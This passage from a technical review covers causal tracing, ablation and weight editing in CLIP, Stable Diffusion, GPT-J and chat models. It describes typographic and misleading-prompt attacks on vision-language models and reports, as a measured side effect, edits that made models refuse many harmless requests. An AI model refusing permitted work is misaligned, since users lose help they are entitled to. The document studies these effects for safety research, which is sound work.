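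Tests of typographic attacks supply matched pairs. For harmful content, the ViSU pairs are less well matched because each combines a real photo with a synthetic picture. For stereotypes, FACET has no matched pairs.

The result also depends on how much is restored at once. If twelve neighbouring layers each add a little to an association, restoring one may recover too little to notice, while restoring all twelve recovers most of it. But restoring a larger group of layers locates the association less precisely, and restoring every layer at every position reproduces the clean run.

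Finally, the result depends on which score the researchers measure. In the dog example from the first section, raising the similarity with "piggy bank" from 0.20 to 0.28 raised its probability from 0.1% to 73%. If restoring one head brings the similarity halfway back, to 0.24, the probability reaches only 4.7%. The head then recovers 50% of the effect on similarity but only about 6% of the effect on probability. The softmax makes single components look weak whenever several must act together to change the winning label.

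### Tracing CLIP's text encoder in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, traced a CLIP text encoder as part of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. The encoder turns each caption token into a vector. A second network, the UNet, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. At each step, the UNet's cross-attention layers read the caption's vectors.

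The team wrote captions about four kinds of attribute: objects in a place (168 captions), artistic styles (560), colours (560) and animals doing something (56). They left viewpoint and counting out of the main analysis because the intact generator often gets them wrong, and tracing requires a clean run that gets the attribute right. To corrupt a caption such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vectors of the words that name the attribute. Then they restored one layer at a time, either in the text encoder, which has 12 self-attention and 12 MLP layers, or in the UNet, which has 70 layers of several types. In the UNet, they restored the chosen layer at every denoising step.

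The team scored each restoration with CLIP-Score, the similarity that a CLIP model assigns to the generated picture and the original caption. People looked at the pictures for ten captions per attribute and marked which restorations had brought the attribute back. The team used the scores of those restorations to set a cut-off, and called a layer causal if its score on the full set was above it.

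Only one state in the text encoder produced pictures that fitted the caption when it was restored. For all four attributes, this was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, for example "Gogh". Basu and colleagues found the same single state in the larger CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion v2.1. In GPT, by contrast, the middle MLP layers mattered most.

In the UNet, by contrast, many layers passed the cut-off, and they varied with the attribute. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions, and a middle cross-attention layer was causal only for actions. In a harsher test, the team replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring some layers still brought the object back, so their activations alone carried enough information to draw it.

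These results come from interventions, so they are causal evidence, but they show what is enough to restore an attribute, not what the generator needs. "Only one" also depends on the cut-off, since a layer that restores a quarter of Van Gogh's style counts as non-causal. Because a CLIP model does the scoring, any blind spot it shares with the encoder under study will distort the trace.

The first layer's role is also unclear. The tokens of a name first exchange information there, so restoring the layer's output at "Gogh" may supply a representation of the full name, while later layers or the UNet may hold the knowledge of how Van Gogh painted. Basu and colleagues' editing experiments give more direct evidence that this knowledge is in the first layer. Their method, DiffQuickFix, removed a style when applied to this layer but failed on later self-attention layers.

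The findings may not apply to search and classification, which compare a picture with the single vector at the end of the text. The UNet instead uses the vectors of all the tokens.

### Where tracing failed, and LocoGen

A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that the finding does not hold for all generators. They ran the same kind of trace on newer models and found no single causal state in the text encoders of SD-XL and DeepFloyd. About 5% of the UNet layers were causal in SD-XL, and none had a strong effect in DeepFloyd.

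SD-XL combines two CLIP-type text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a model trained on text alone. The team suggests that a single causal state appears only when a CLIP encoder works by itself. In SD-XL, the second encoder might compensate for the first or interfere with the restoration. If noise corrupts both encoders, restoring a layer in one still leaves the other's output corrupted. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and two exceptions are weak evidence for a general rule.

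The team devised LocoGen to replace tracing in the UNet. It keeps the caption intact for most cross-attention layers and gives a few a different one. To locate Van Gogh's style, for instance, most layers receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh", while a small group receives "A house in the style of a painting". If the resulting image no longer looks like a Van Gogh, that group controls the style.

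Testing every possible group of layers would take too long, because SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers can form 54,740 groups of three. LocoGen tests only groups of neighbouring layers, which leaves 68 groups of three. For each group, it generates pictures for a set of captions and averages their CLIP-Scores. For styles and objects, it picks the group whose pictures fit the original captions worst. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, it picks the group whose pictures best fit captions with the updated fact. The team repeats this for different group sizes and keeps the smallest size whose best group passes a threshold.

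In Stable Diffusion v1.5, two neighbouring layers were enough, starting at layer 8 for style and at layer 6 for objects and facts. In SD-XL, the groups had three to five layers, starting at layer 45 for style and facts and at layer 15 for objects. DeepFloyd was again the exception, because the location changed with the caption, and was layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swap, and judged that the attribute had changed in about 93% of cases. They saw only swaps in the layers that LocoGen had chosen, so the figure doesn't show how often swapping other layers would have had the same effect. The CLIP-Scores can be used to compare different groups of layers.

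By Vig and colleagues' definitions, LocoGen measures an indirect effect, that of changing the caption, with the chosen layers as the mediator. Basu and colleagues instead call it a direct effect, in contrast to tracing. Tracing starts with a damaged run and repairs one part, while LocoGen starts with an intact run and disturbs one part. LocoGen therefore tests which layers are necessary for generation, which is more useful for removing a style. Basu and colleagues' editing method, LocoEdit, rewrites weights in the layers LocoGen finds. But LocoGen can miss a set of layers that aren't neighbours, and it can't be applied directly to CLIP, whose two encoders have no cross-attention layers.

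The team also looked for style in individual neurons within the chosen layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to captions with and without the style, a correlational score, and then switched off the top 50 or 100 of 1,280. The style faded more with 100 neurons off than with 50, but the pictures also got worse. Some of those neurons presumably serve other attributes too.

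### Tracing models that take pictures as input

Researchers have also traced models that take pictures as input and produce text, the reverse of image generators. In 2023, Palit and colleagues published a tracing tool for BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* lists their work among several studies that traced which layers guide such answers. It also reports that Quantmeyer and colleagues (2024) traced CLIP itself and identified heads in the text encoder that process negation. The ability to process negation is worth keeping, but the same approach could in principle locate an unwanted association.

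The more recent *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) studies medical models that answer questions about scans. It looks at cases where a misleading sentence in the prompt overrides a correct reading of the image. For instance, a chest X-ray may clearly show pneumonia, but when the prompt adds "no cough reported", the model answers that there is no pneumonia. This resembles a typographic attack, except that the misleading words are in the prompt, not the picture.

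Their clean run uses the same image and question without the misleading sentence. They copy its states into the run with the sentence, so a successful restoration makes the failure disappear. As the score, they use a margin, $\delta = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$, which is positive when the model prefers the wrong answer. Each layer $l$ gets the score

$$S(l) = |\delta_{\text{conflict}} - \delta_{\text{clean}}| - |\delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \delta_{\text{clean}}|$$

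Suppose the margin is −2 without the misleading sentence, +1 with it, and −1 after restoring layer 15. The sentence shifts the margin by 3, and restoring the layer reduces that shift to 1, so the layer scores 3 − 1 = 2, or two thirds of the original shift. In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model with 36 layers of 32 heads each, layers 12 to 17 had the highest scores.

The two prompts can differ in length, so the positions of their tokens don't line up. Zhu and colleagues therefore restore only a window of tokens around the answer. They tried windows of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens and chose 8 because its layer scores agreed best with the median of all five. But if the scores shift steadily as the window grows, 8 will match the median simply because it is the middle size, whether or not it is the right choice. The window does matter, as agreement dropped from 0.999 with 8 tokens to 0.747 when they restored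 the full sequence.

After narrowing the search to a band of layers, the team switched from tracing to ablation, reducing the output of each head nearly to zero. They selected the heads whose ablation weakened the misleading sentence's effect without reducing accuracy much on ordinary questions. For VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, this left six of Hulu-Med 4B's 1,152 heads. The table shows the share of questions on which the model followed the misleading sentence.

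| Place of the misleading sentence | Intact model | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 33.3% | 33.6% | 15.4% |
| Before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |

The selected heads clearly have more effect than an equal number of random ones. They are not the whole cause, though, since the model still follows the misleading sentence in 70% of cases when it comes right before the answer. The starting rates are puzzling. Zhu and colleagues write that they kept only questions where the misleading text flipped the model's answer, which should put the intact model at 100%. Perhaps they filtered with one placement of the sentence and tested with others.

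They report negligible damage to ordinary answers, but their figures show a noticeable drop. On questions without misleading text, all of which the intact model answered correctly, accuracy fell to 96.4% with the selected heads off and to 94.9% with random heads off.

The paper covers a second failure, in which the model gives a definite diagnosis although the relevant part of the image is missing. The team tested for this by blacking out the diagnostic region and allowing the answer "unknown". They located the failure by turning down whole layers and then single heads, without restoring any clean states, so the evidence again comes from ablation. On SLAKE, another set of medical questions, switching off six late heads in Hulu-Med 4B raised the share of "unknown" answers from 37.9% to 65.2%, compared with 45.5% when random heads were switched off. Accuracy on intact images fell from 100%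 to 90.7%, so part of the increase in "unknown" answers may come from the model becoming less willing or less able to answer at all.

Zhu and colleagues assume that when one head is set to zero, the others don't compensate, because each head only adds its output to the residual stream. This is true within a layer but not across layers. In their own follow-up, later layers attended less to the misleading sentence once the selected heads were off. This change was helpful, but it confirms that later heads respond to the output of earlier ones.

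All of the heads they switched off are in the language decoder, which writes the answer after the image encoder has processed the scan. The experiments show how the decoder weighs an image against a sentence, but not whether the encoder had already lost or distorted something in the image.

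## Whether the traced location is the right place to edit

Someone who has traced a behaviour and wants to remove it has to decide where to edit, and the usual reasoning runs like this:

1. Restoring the component brings the behaviour back, so the component mediates the behaviour.
2. Changing a mediator changes the behaviour.
3. So the strongest mediator is the best place to edit.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The first two statements suggest at most that an edit there will have some effect, and in the apple example it had very little because another head took over. To call the location the best place to edit, we also need to know that no other place works as well or does less harm. Suppose that in the encoder that reads "pizza" off a note on an apple, one late head passes the word to the CLS token. An engineer could edit that head, an earlier layer that assembles the letters, or a later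 layer that turns the word into a category. All three edits might stop the wrong answer, and one might preserve more of the encoder's useful reading ability than the others, but a trace that ranks the late head first doesn't compare the edits.

Many studies locate a behaviour, edit the part they found, and treat the change in behaviour as confirmation of the localisation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that this test doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, or that the same edit would have failed elsewhere.

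### A test on 652 facts

In that paper, Hase and colleagues tested the premise on GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 facts that the model completes correctly, of the kind "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in Spain". For each fact, they traced the MLP blocks, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. Separately, they edited the model to give a false answer, such as Sweden, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. They measured success by the rewrite score:

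$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Sweden}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Sweden})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Sweden})}$$

The score is the increase in probability divided by the largest possible increase. If the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

The main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had designed based on their tracing results. It alters one weight matrix in one MLP block. In GPT-J the usual choice is layer 6, where the average rewrite score was 99%, but ROME also scored above 96% at every other layer except the last. The edits at layer 6 worked even though tracing had located many of the facts well away from it, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

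Hase and colleagues then measured how well they could predict the rewrite score, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. Predicting from the edited layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 94.8%.

ROME succeeds almost everywhere, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain, so this result alone might be a ceiling effect. Success varies more with the other methods tested. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its change over several layers (five here). Of the remaining two methods, one fine-tunes a single layer and the other fine-tunes five, and both limit how much each weight can change. With MEMIT, the choice of layer explained 67.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 67.8%.

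### Five versions of the editing problem

Tracing may be a poor guide for inserting a falsehood but a good one for some other kind of edit. To test this, the team tried five kinds of edit, each with all four methods. The third column gives the range across methods, and the last column gives the largest gain from any method.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variation explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
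|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer to the noised prompt more likely | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely although noise hides the university's name | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

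Fact Erasure is the closest of these to removing an unsafe association, and there the tracing effect added almost nothing.

Fact Forcing is a small exception. With fine-tuning, tracing added 2.7 points (one layer) and 3.2 points (five layers), which is more than chance would explain. Fact Amplification has the same target and also raises its probability, but it shows no comparable gain with fine-tuning, so neither feature can explain the result. Fact Forcing differs in using the same noised input as tracing. Tracing therefore predicted an edit's success best when the edit had to do nearly the same thing as the restoration. Nobody needs that edit in practice, and even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

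The result was the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one might expect the location to matter most. It was also the same when the team located facts by ablation, setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much of the answer's probability disappeared. Tracing did little to predict side effects, explaining at most 2 further points of the variation in how far an edit disturbed facts about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris. Side effects did depend on which layer was edited. Later layers were generally better for preserving the subject's other properties, but earlier layers mostly did better on the remaining measures.

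Each block adds to the residual stream, and Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong enough addition in one layer can override what several others contribute. This could explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact, but they did not test it. They still see value in tracing, which in their view shows where the network carries information rather than where an edit would work best. Tracing did help at a coarser level. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when applied at that token.

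The experiments cover short factual prompts in two GPT models. It is an open question whether an association between a harmless caption and a violent picture would behave the same way.

### DiffQuickFix

One edit to Stable Diffusion's text encoder seems to contradict all this. Tracing had singled out the encoder's first self-attention layer, so Basu and colleagues built DiffQuickFix to change only that layer. The method updates the last of the layer's four weight matrices, $W_{out}$, which transforms the attention heads' output before it enters the residual stream.

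Suppose the aim is to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal. Let $k$ be the vector that reaches $W_{out}$ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and let $v$ be what the original matrix, $W'$, puts out for "Taj Mahal". The new matrix should turn $k$ into $v$ but otherwise stay close to the old one. For a list of such pairs, this means minimising

$$\sum_{i} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2$$

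where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to resist change. No training is necessary, because the problem has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

With a single pair, the effect on any other vector $x$ is easy to work out:

$$Wx = W'x + \frac{k \cdot x}{\lambda + k \cdot k}\,(v - W'k)$$

The edit changes the output for $x$ in proportion to the overlap between $x$ and $k$. If $x$ is $k$ and $\lambda$ is small, the output is almost exactly $v$, and if $x$ is at right angles to $k$, the output stays the same. The edit will therefore also change the output for names that the encoder represents much like "Eiffel Tower".

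The update takes less than a second, which is about a thousand times faster than removing a concept by fine-tuning the UNet. The team measured success by the CLIP-Score between the pictures and the concept's name. One edit that removed the styles of 50 artists lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.21. When the team updated five outdated facts, such as who the US president was, the score for the outdated name fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

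When the team applied the same update to the encoder's other eleven self-attention layers, the images changed little. This comparison tests whether the traced location is the right place to edit, and in this case editing there worked better. This is possibly because later tokens have already copied the name's meaning by the other layers, so correcting it at one token comes too late.

But the comparison covers only one kind of edit. The slower methods that fine-tune the UNet achieved similar CLIP-Scores, so editing a different place with a different method worked about as well. The traced layer's advantage is that an edit there works and takes very little compute. That edit also redirects a name rather than deleting the concept. The prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced a Van Gogh after the team had removed his style, and prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel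 Tower.

### LocoEdit

For generators where tracing found no single layer in the text encoder, Basu and colleagues used LocoGen, which locates a concept by swapping the caption in a few of the UNet's cross-attention layers. Their editing method, LocoEdit, makes that change permanent by adjusting the key and value matrices, which take the caption as input, in each chosen layer. It uses a formula of the same type as DiffQuickFix's to give "A house in the style of Van Gogh" the effect that "A house in the style of a painting" had before.

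This worked in two versions of Stable Diffusion, in the fine-tuned variant OpenJourney, and in SD-XL, although styles faded less in SD-XL and the newer version of Stable Diffusion. The team reports that editing the located layers gave better results than editing all the layers. This supports editing only a few layers, but it doesn't show that the located layers are a better choice than another small set.

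In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found layers that controlled the image, but editing them with LocoEdit had little effect. LocoEdit remaps only the last token of the subject's name. In CLIP's text encoder, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, and the last token of the name holds most of the relevant information. DeepFloyd's text encoder lets tokens attend in both directions, so other tokens also carry the concept. The location passed the causal test, but the edit failed because it didn't reproduce the intervention used in that test.

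Together with Fact Forcing, this suggests that localisation predicts where an edit will work to the extent that both change the network in the same way, which is a weaker claim than the original argument. LocoGen replaces the caption input to a layer, and LocoEdit imitates that replacement. Causal tracing, however, repairs a corrupted run, which is very different from inserting a new fact into an intact one.

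### Removing a component instead of rewriting it

By this rule, the choice of where to edit is better supported for removal than for rewriting. If researchers set a head's output to zero and the encoder stops reading the note on the apple, they have already carried out the edit they are considering. Making it permanent has the same effect as long as they keep the same replacement value. An ablation that replaces the head's output with its average is weaker evidence about what happens when the output is permanently set to zero.

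The finding that ablation failed to predict edit success in GPT-J doesn't count against this, because the two interventions again differed. The ablation removed MLP outputs, while the edit wrote a new answer into the weights.

Even so, the premise about other places remains open until someone compares them. For harmful behaviour, the closest comparisons come from text-only language models.

### Toxic text in GPT2-XL

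Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, traced toxic language in GPT2-XL. They selected 1,298 prompts that look harmless but usually lead to a toxic continuation, as judged by an automatic classifier. These prompts have no subject like "Space Needle" to corrupt, so they split each prompt into phrases and added noise to the phrase with the highest toxicity score. They then tested which restorations brought back the first word of the toxic continuation. On average, restoring the first six MLP layers had the largest effects.

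The next experiment used MEMIT to make the model answer these prompts with a stock refusal, and compared editing the traced layers with editing random ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
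| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity far more than editing the traced ones, with almost the same perplexity. By these figures alone, the traced layers were a bad place to edit, but text can also get a low toxicity score because it has no content. Das and colleagues print one continuation, from a model with random layers edited, that repeats the words "provocative prompts" over and over. A damaged encoder can look safe in much the same way. On a sample of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 rated the coherence of the output at 2.73 after edits to random layers and 3.29 after edits to the traced layers.

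The team also tried deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic word without supplying a replacement. Tracing did better on this task, which is closer to removing an association. The figures come from the same 100 prompts.

| Deletion in | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers among the first 15 | 19.4% | 125.9 | 3.69 |
| Traced layers | 22.3% | 102.4 | 3.82 |

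Editing the traced layers reduced toxicity by about three points less but did clearly less damage to the model's predictions. So tracing may help find a place where deletion does less harm, even if it isn't the place with the largest effect. The evidence is thin because it comes from one old model and the team didn't check whether the edits carried over to other prompts. They also averaged single-layer random edits over five runs but report no such average for the multi-layer ones, so chance could account for part of the difference.

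### An audit of methods for choosing neurons

Tracing every neuron takes a lot of compute, so many researchers rank neurons by an attribution score and edit those at the top. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rankings find neurons that matter. They set one row of a weight matrix to zero, which silences one output of that matrix. In the first matrices of an MLP block, this amounts to switching off a neuron. They also zeroed rows in the attention blocks.

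They compared seven ways of ranking rows. Two standard attribution methods start from the model's output score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the layers and divides it among the units, while integrated gradients (IG) adds up the score's sensitivity along a path of inputs. A third method combined the two. The other four used weight size, average activation, Wanda (a product of weights and activations), and random order.

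The first test measured general language ability after deleting the lowest-ranked rows, which should do little damage if the ranking is right. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, deleting the bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 66 with the combined ranking, 98 with IG and 830 with LRP, but about 140,000 with average activation and 360,000 with Wanda. Even 66 is poor, since the team treats 40 to 52 as a collapse in later experiments. Average activation and Wanda still gave the most reproducible rankings when the team changed the amount of sample text, so a reproducible ranking can be wrong.

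In the second test, the team tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests by deleting rows that favour answering them. They took 64 pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts and scored each row by how much more it promoted a compliant opening, such as "Sure", on the harmful ones. Rows important for ordinary language lost points. The scores are attributions, and deleting the top rows is the causal test. The control deleted the same number of random rows in each layer, averaged over three draws. These are the refusal rates on 500 harmful prompts per topic, for LLaMA-3.1-8B with LRP:

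| Topic | Selected rows deleted | Layer-matched random rows deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The team picked the best of 36 settings for the selected rows, but this advantage can hardly explain differences this large. The choice of rows within a layer evidently matters as well as the choice of layers.

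More than one set of rows can work for this edit. LRP and IG both produced refusals, yet their lists of the top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6%, counted as shared rows divided by all rows on either list. About nine in ten of the rows on one list were therefore missing from the other. Eswar and colleagues call refusal redundant for this reason, and they claim only that their rows are sufficient for the edit and more effective than random ones, not that they are necessary. Answering harmful requests, the behaviour that the edit removes, seems to depend on both sets of rows, since editing either set can stop it. In the apple example, by contrast, deleting one head achieved little.

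If several cuts work, the sensible choice is the one with the smallest side effects, and here the side effects were large. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Medical and legal prompts required deleting up to 10% of all rows, which reduced mathematics accuracy to about zero.

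Which ranking worked better also depended on the model. IG beat LRP in nine of ten comparisons on two small LLaMA models, but the two methods were even on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. So a ranking that worked well on one language model still needs an ablation test on the next, and especially on an image-text encoder.

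## Finding the smallest set of components and switching it off

Ablating every combination of ViT-L/14's 384 heads and tens of thousands of neurons would take far too long, so researchers usually rank the components by a score that is quick to compute, then ablate only those near the top. In CLIP, they can get this score from the way the image encoder builds its output.

### The embedding as a sum of contributions

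Because every block only adds to the residual stream, the final CLS vector is its starting value plus all the blocks' outputs, and the image embedding $M(I)$ is this vector multiplied by the projection matrix $P$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so Gandelsman and colleagues write the embedding as

$$M(I) = P[Z^{0}]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{cls}$$

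An attention block's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs. Head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes

$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is again the head's attention to position $i$ and $W$ its fixed matrix. This contribution is a vector in the space that pictures and texts share. Its dot product with a text vector therefore shows how far the head moves the picture towards that text.

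In the example of the apple with the "pizza" note, the image's similarity with "pizza" might exceed its similarity with "apple" by 0.05. Each component's share of this margin is the dot product of its contribution with the difference between the two text vectors, divided by the length of the image embedding. With invented numbers, one head might supply +0.04, a second +0.02, a third −0.03, and everything else together +0.02, which would put the first head at the top of the list.

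The formula leaves out a normalisation step. Before the projection, many versions of CLIP rescale the CLS vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Gandelsman and colleagues measure this deviation during the run and treat it as a constant for that picture, which keeps the sum exact. But removing a head changes the deviation, and so changes the size of every other contribution.

### Labelling heads with TextSpan

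A ranking for one pair of labels doesn't show what else a head does. TextSpan describes a head's output more generally, in these steps:

1. Run the encoder on many pictures and store the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Encode a pool of sentences with the text encoder, and keep only the part of each text vector that the head's contributions can express.
3. Compute the dot product of every sentence with every stored contribution, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
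4. Subtract that sentence's direction from all the contributions and all the text vectors, then go back to step 3 until there are enough labels.

Step 3 selects for variation because a constant output can't distinguish pictures. Suppose one sentence has dot products of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 with the head's contributions to four pictures, and another has 0.5 for all four. Both average 0.5, but TextSpan picks the first. Without the subtraction in step 4, the next label would probably be a paraphrase of the last one.

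ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 sentences in the pool. To check how much the labels capture, the team took the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 and kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 labels could express. They replaced all other terms with averages. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact model.

For one head in the second-last layer, the top five labels described photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X, which makes it an obvious candidate for the apple problem. But a head in the last layer has the labels "A photo with the letter N", "A photo with the letter J", "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle", and it is hard to say whether it is also a candidate. TextSpan also can't produce a label that isn't in the pool, so if no sentence there mentions threats, a head that responds to threats will get some other description.

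The labels did help on Waterbirds, the test set with misleading backgrounds. The team read the labels, marked the heads that seemed to represent places, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result. The table shows how many percentage points each ablation added to accuracy on the worst-affected group.

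| Model | Accuracy when intact | Change with location heads ablated | Change with the best random set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 | −0.2 |

The gain mentioned in the first section is for ViT-L/14. It is much larger than the gains for the other two models, and in ViT-L/14 even switching off a lucky random set of components gained ten points. In ViT-H/14, accuracy on waterbirds photographed against water also fell, from 69.8% to 62.3%, presumably because the background had been helping the model classify them.

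### Why a contribution is not yet a causal effect

The decomposition describes a single run of the intact encoder. It shows what a head added to the output, but not what the output would have been without that head. Removing the head may change the output by more than the head's own contribution if later layers rely on it, or by less if they compensate for its absence.

The Waterbirds experiment doesn't settle this, because the team changed only terms in the final sum. It was an intervention, but a narrower one than switching the heads off. (Gandelsman and colleagues call a component's term in the sum its "direct effect", which is not the direct effect of causal mediation analysis.)

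The difference matters most for MLP neurons, which affect the output mainly through later heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore followed each neuron's output through one further step. The neuron writes its vector $w$, scaled by its activation $p_i$, at position $i$. Every head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ copies some of that to the CLS vector, and the total is

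$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l'>l} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} p_i\, \alpha_i^{l',h}\; P W^{l',h} w$$

They call this the neuron's second-order effect. It leaves out any influence the neuron has through later MLP blocks or on where later heads attend.

They compared the second-order score with the full effect of an ablation in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6% when they replaced the second-order effects of all the layer's neurons with averages, but only to 52.3% when they replaced the activations themselves and let the later layers respond. The team attributes the difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for the missing neurons. The routes that the second-order score omits could also account for some of it. Either way, the score is useful for finding candidates but overstates the effect of removing them, so someone who plans to switch neurons off should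 go by the full ablation.

The score also shows how specialised neurons are. A single neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of pictures and nearly always pointed along one direction in the shared space. However, when the team described each direction as a combination of text vectors, they found that many neurons mix unrelated things, so they are not ideal for removing a single association. For one neuron, the strongest words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet".

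To test whether such mixtures affect CLIP's answers, the team built misleading pictures from them. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the two apart and looked for unrelated words that those neurons linked to the wrong class. An image generator then drew the right class together with the things those words named. For dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 such pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For the four other pairs, the average was between 5 and 8. The mixtures therefore affect CLIP's answers at least sometimes, and deleting a neuron to remove one concept will also weaken the others it encodes. Deleting just one neuron may not even remove the target concept, since many neurons encode the same concept.

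### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

Once there is a list of candidates, the task is to choose a set from it. Suppose a behaviour counts as present when its rate on a test set is above some threshold. Then, for a given way of ablating components:

- A set is sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything outside the set is off.
- A set is a cut if the behaviour disappears when the set is off and everything else runs normally.
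- A single component is necessary if it is a cut on its own.
- A cut is minimal if switching any part of it back on brings the behaviour back.

Research on circuits mostly looks for small sufficient sets, because they make good explanations. Removal needs a cut.

"Minimal" can also mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$. Components $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output 1 if the inputs differ, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network's answer is 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Each matching pair cancels out, so the answer is always $x_2$. A set of components is sufficient here if it alone always gives the same answer as the full network.

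| Version | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable to the set | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the set | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the set | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set works | $v_1$ |

Testing components one at a time is misleading in the second row. Dropping $v_2$ alone spoils the answer because it leaves $v_3$ without its counterpart, so both seem essential, but dropping both does no harm. The same could happen in an encoder if one head corrects an error that another head adds.

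In general, the only sure way to find the smallest set is to test every subset of heads. With 384 heads, there are $2^{384}$ subsets, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$, which is far too many to test. Limiting the search to sets of three heads still leaves 9.4 million, and each requires a run over the whole dataset.

A greedy search needs much less computation. It goes through the components once and drops each one if the remaining set is still sufficient, which takes 384 tests for 384 heads. Hadad and colleagues prove that the result is subset-minimal if adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The toy network violates this condition, since $v_1$ is sufficient but $v_1$ with $v_2$ is not. Even when the condition holds, a smaller sufficient set may exist.

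### Why the smallest cut may not be the best

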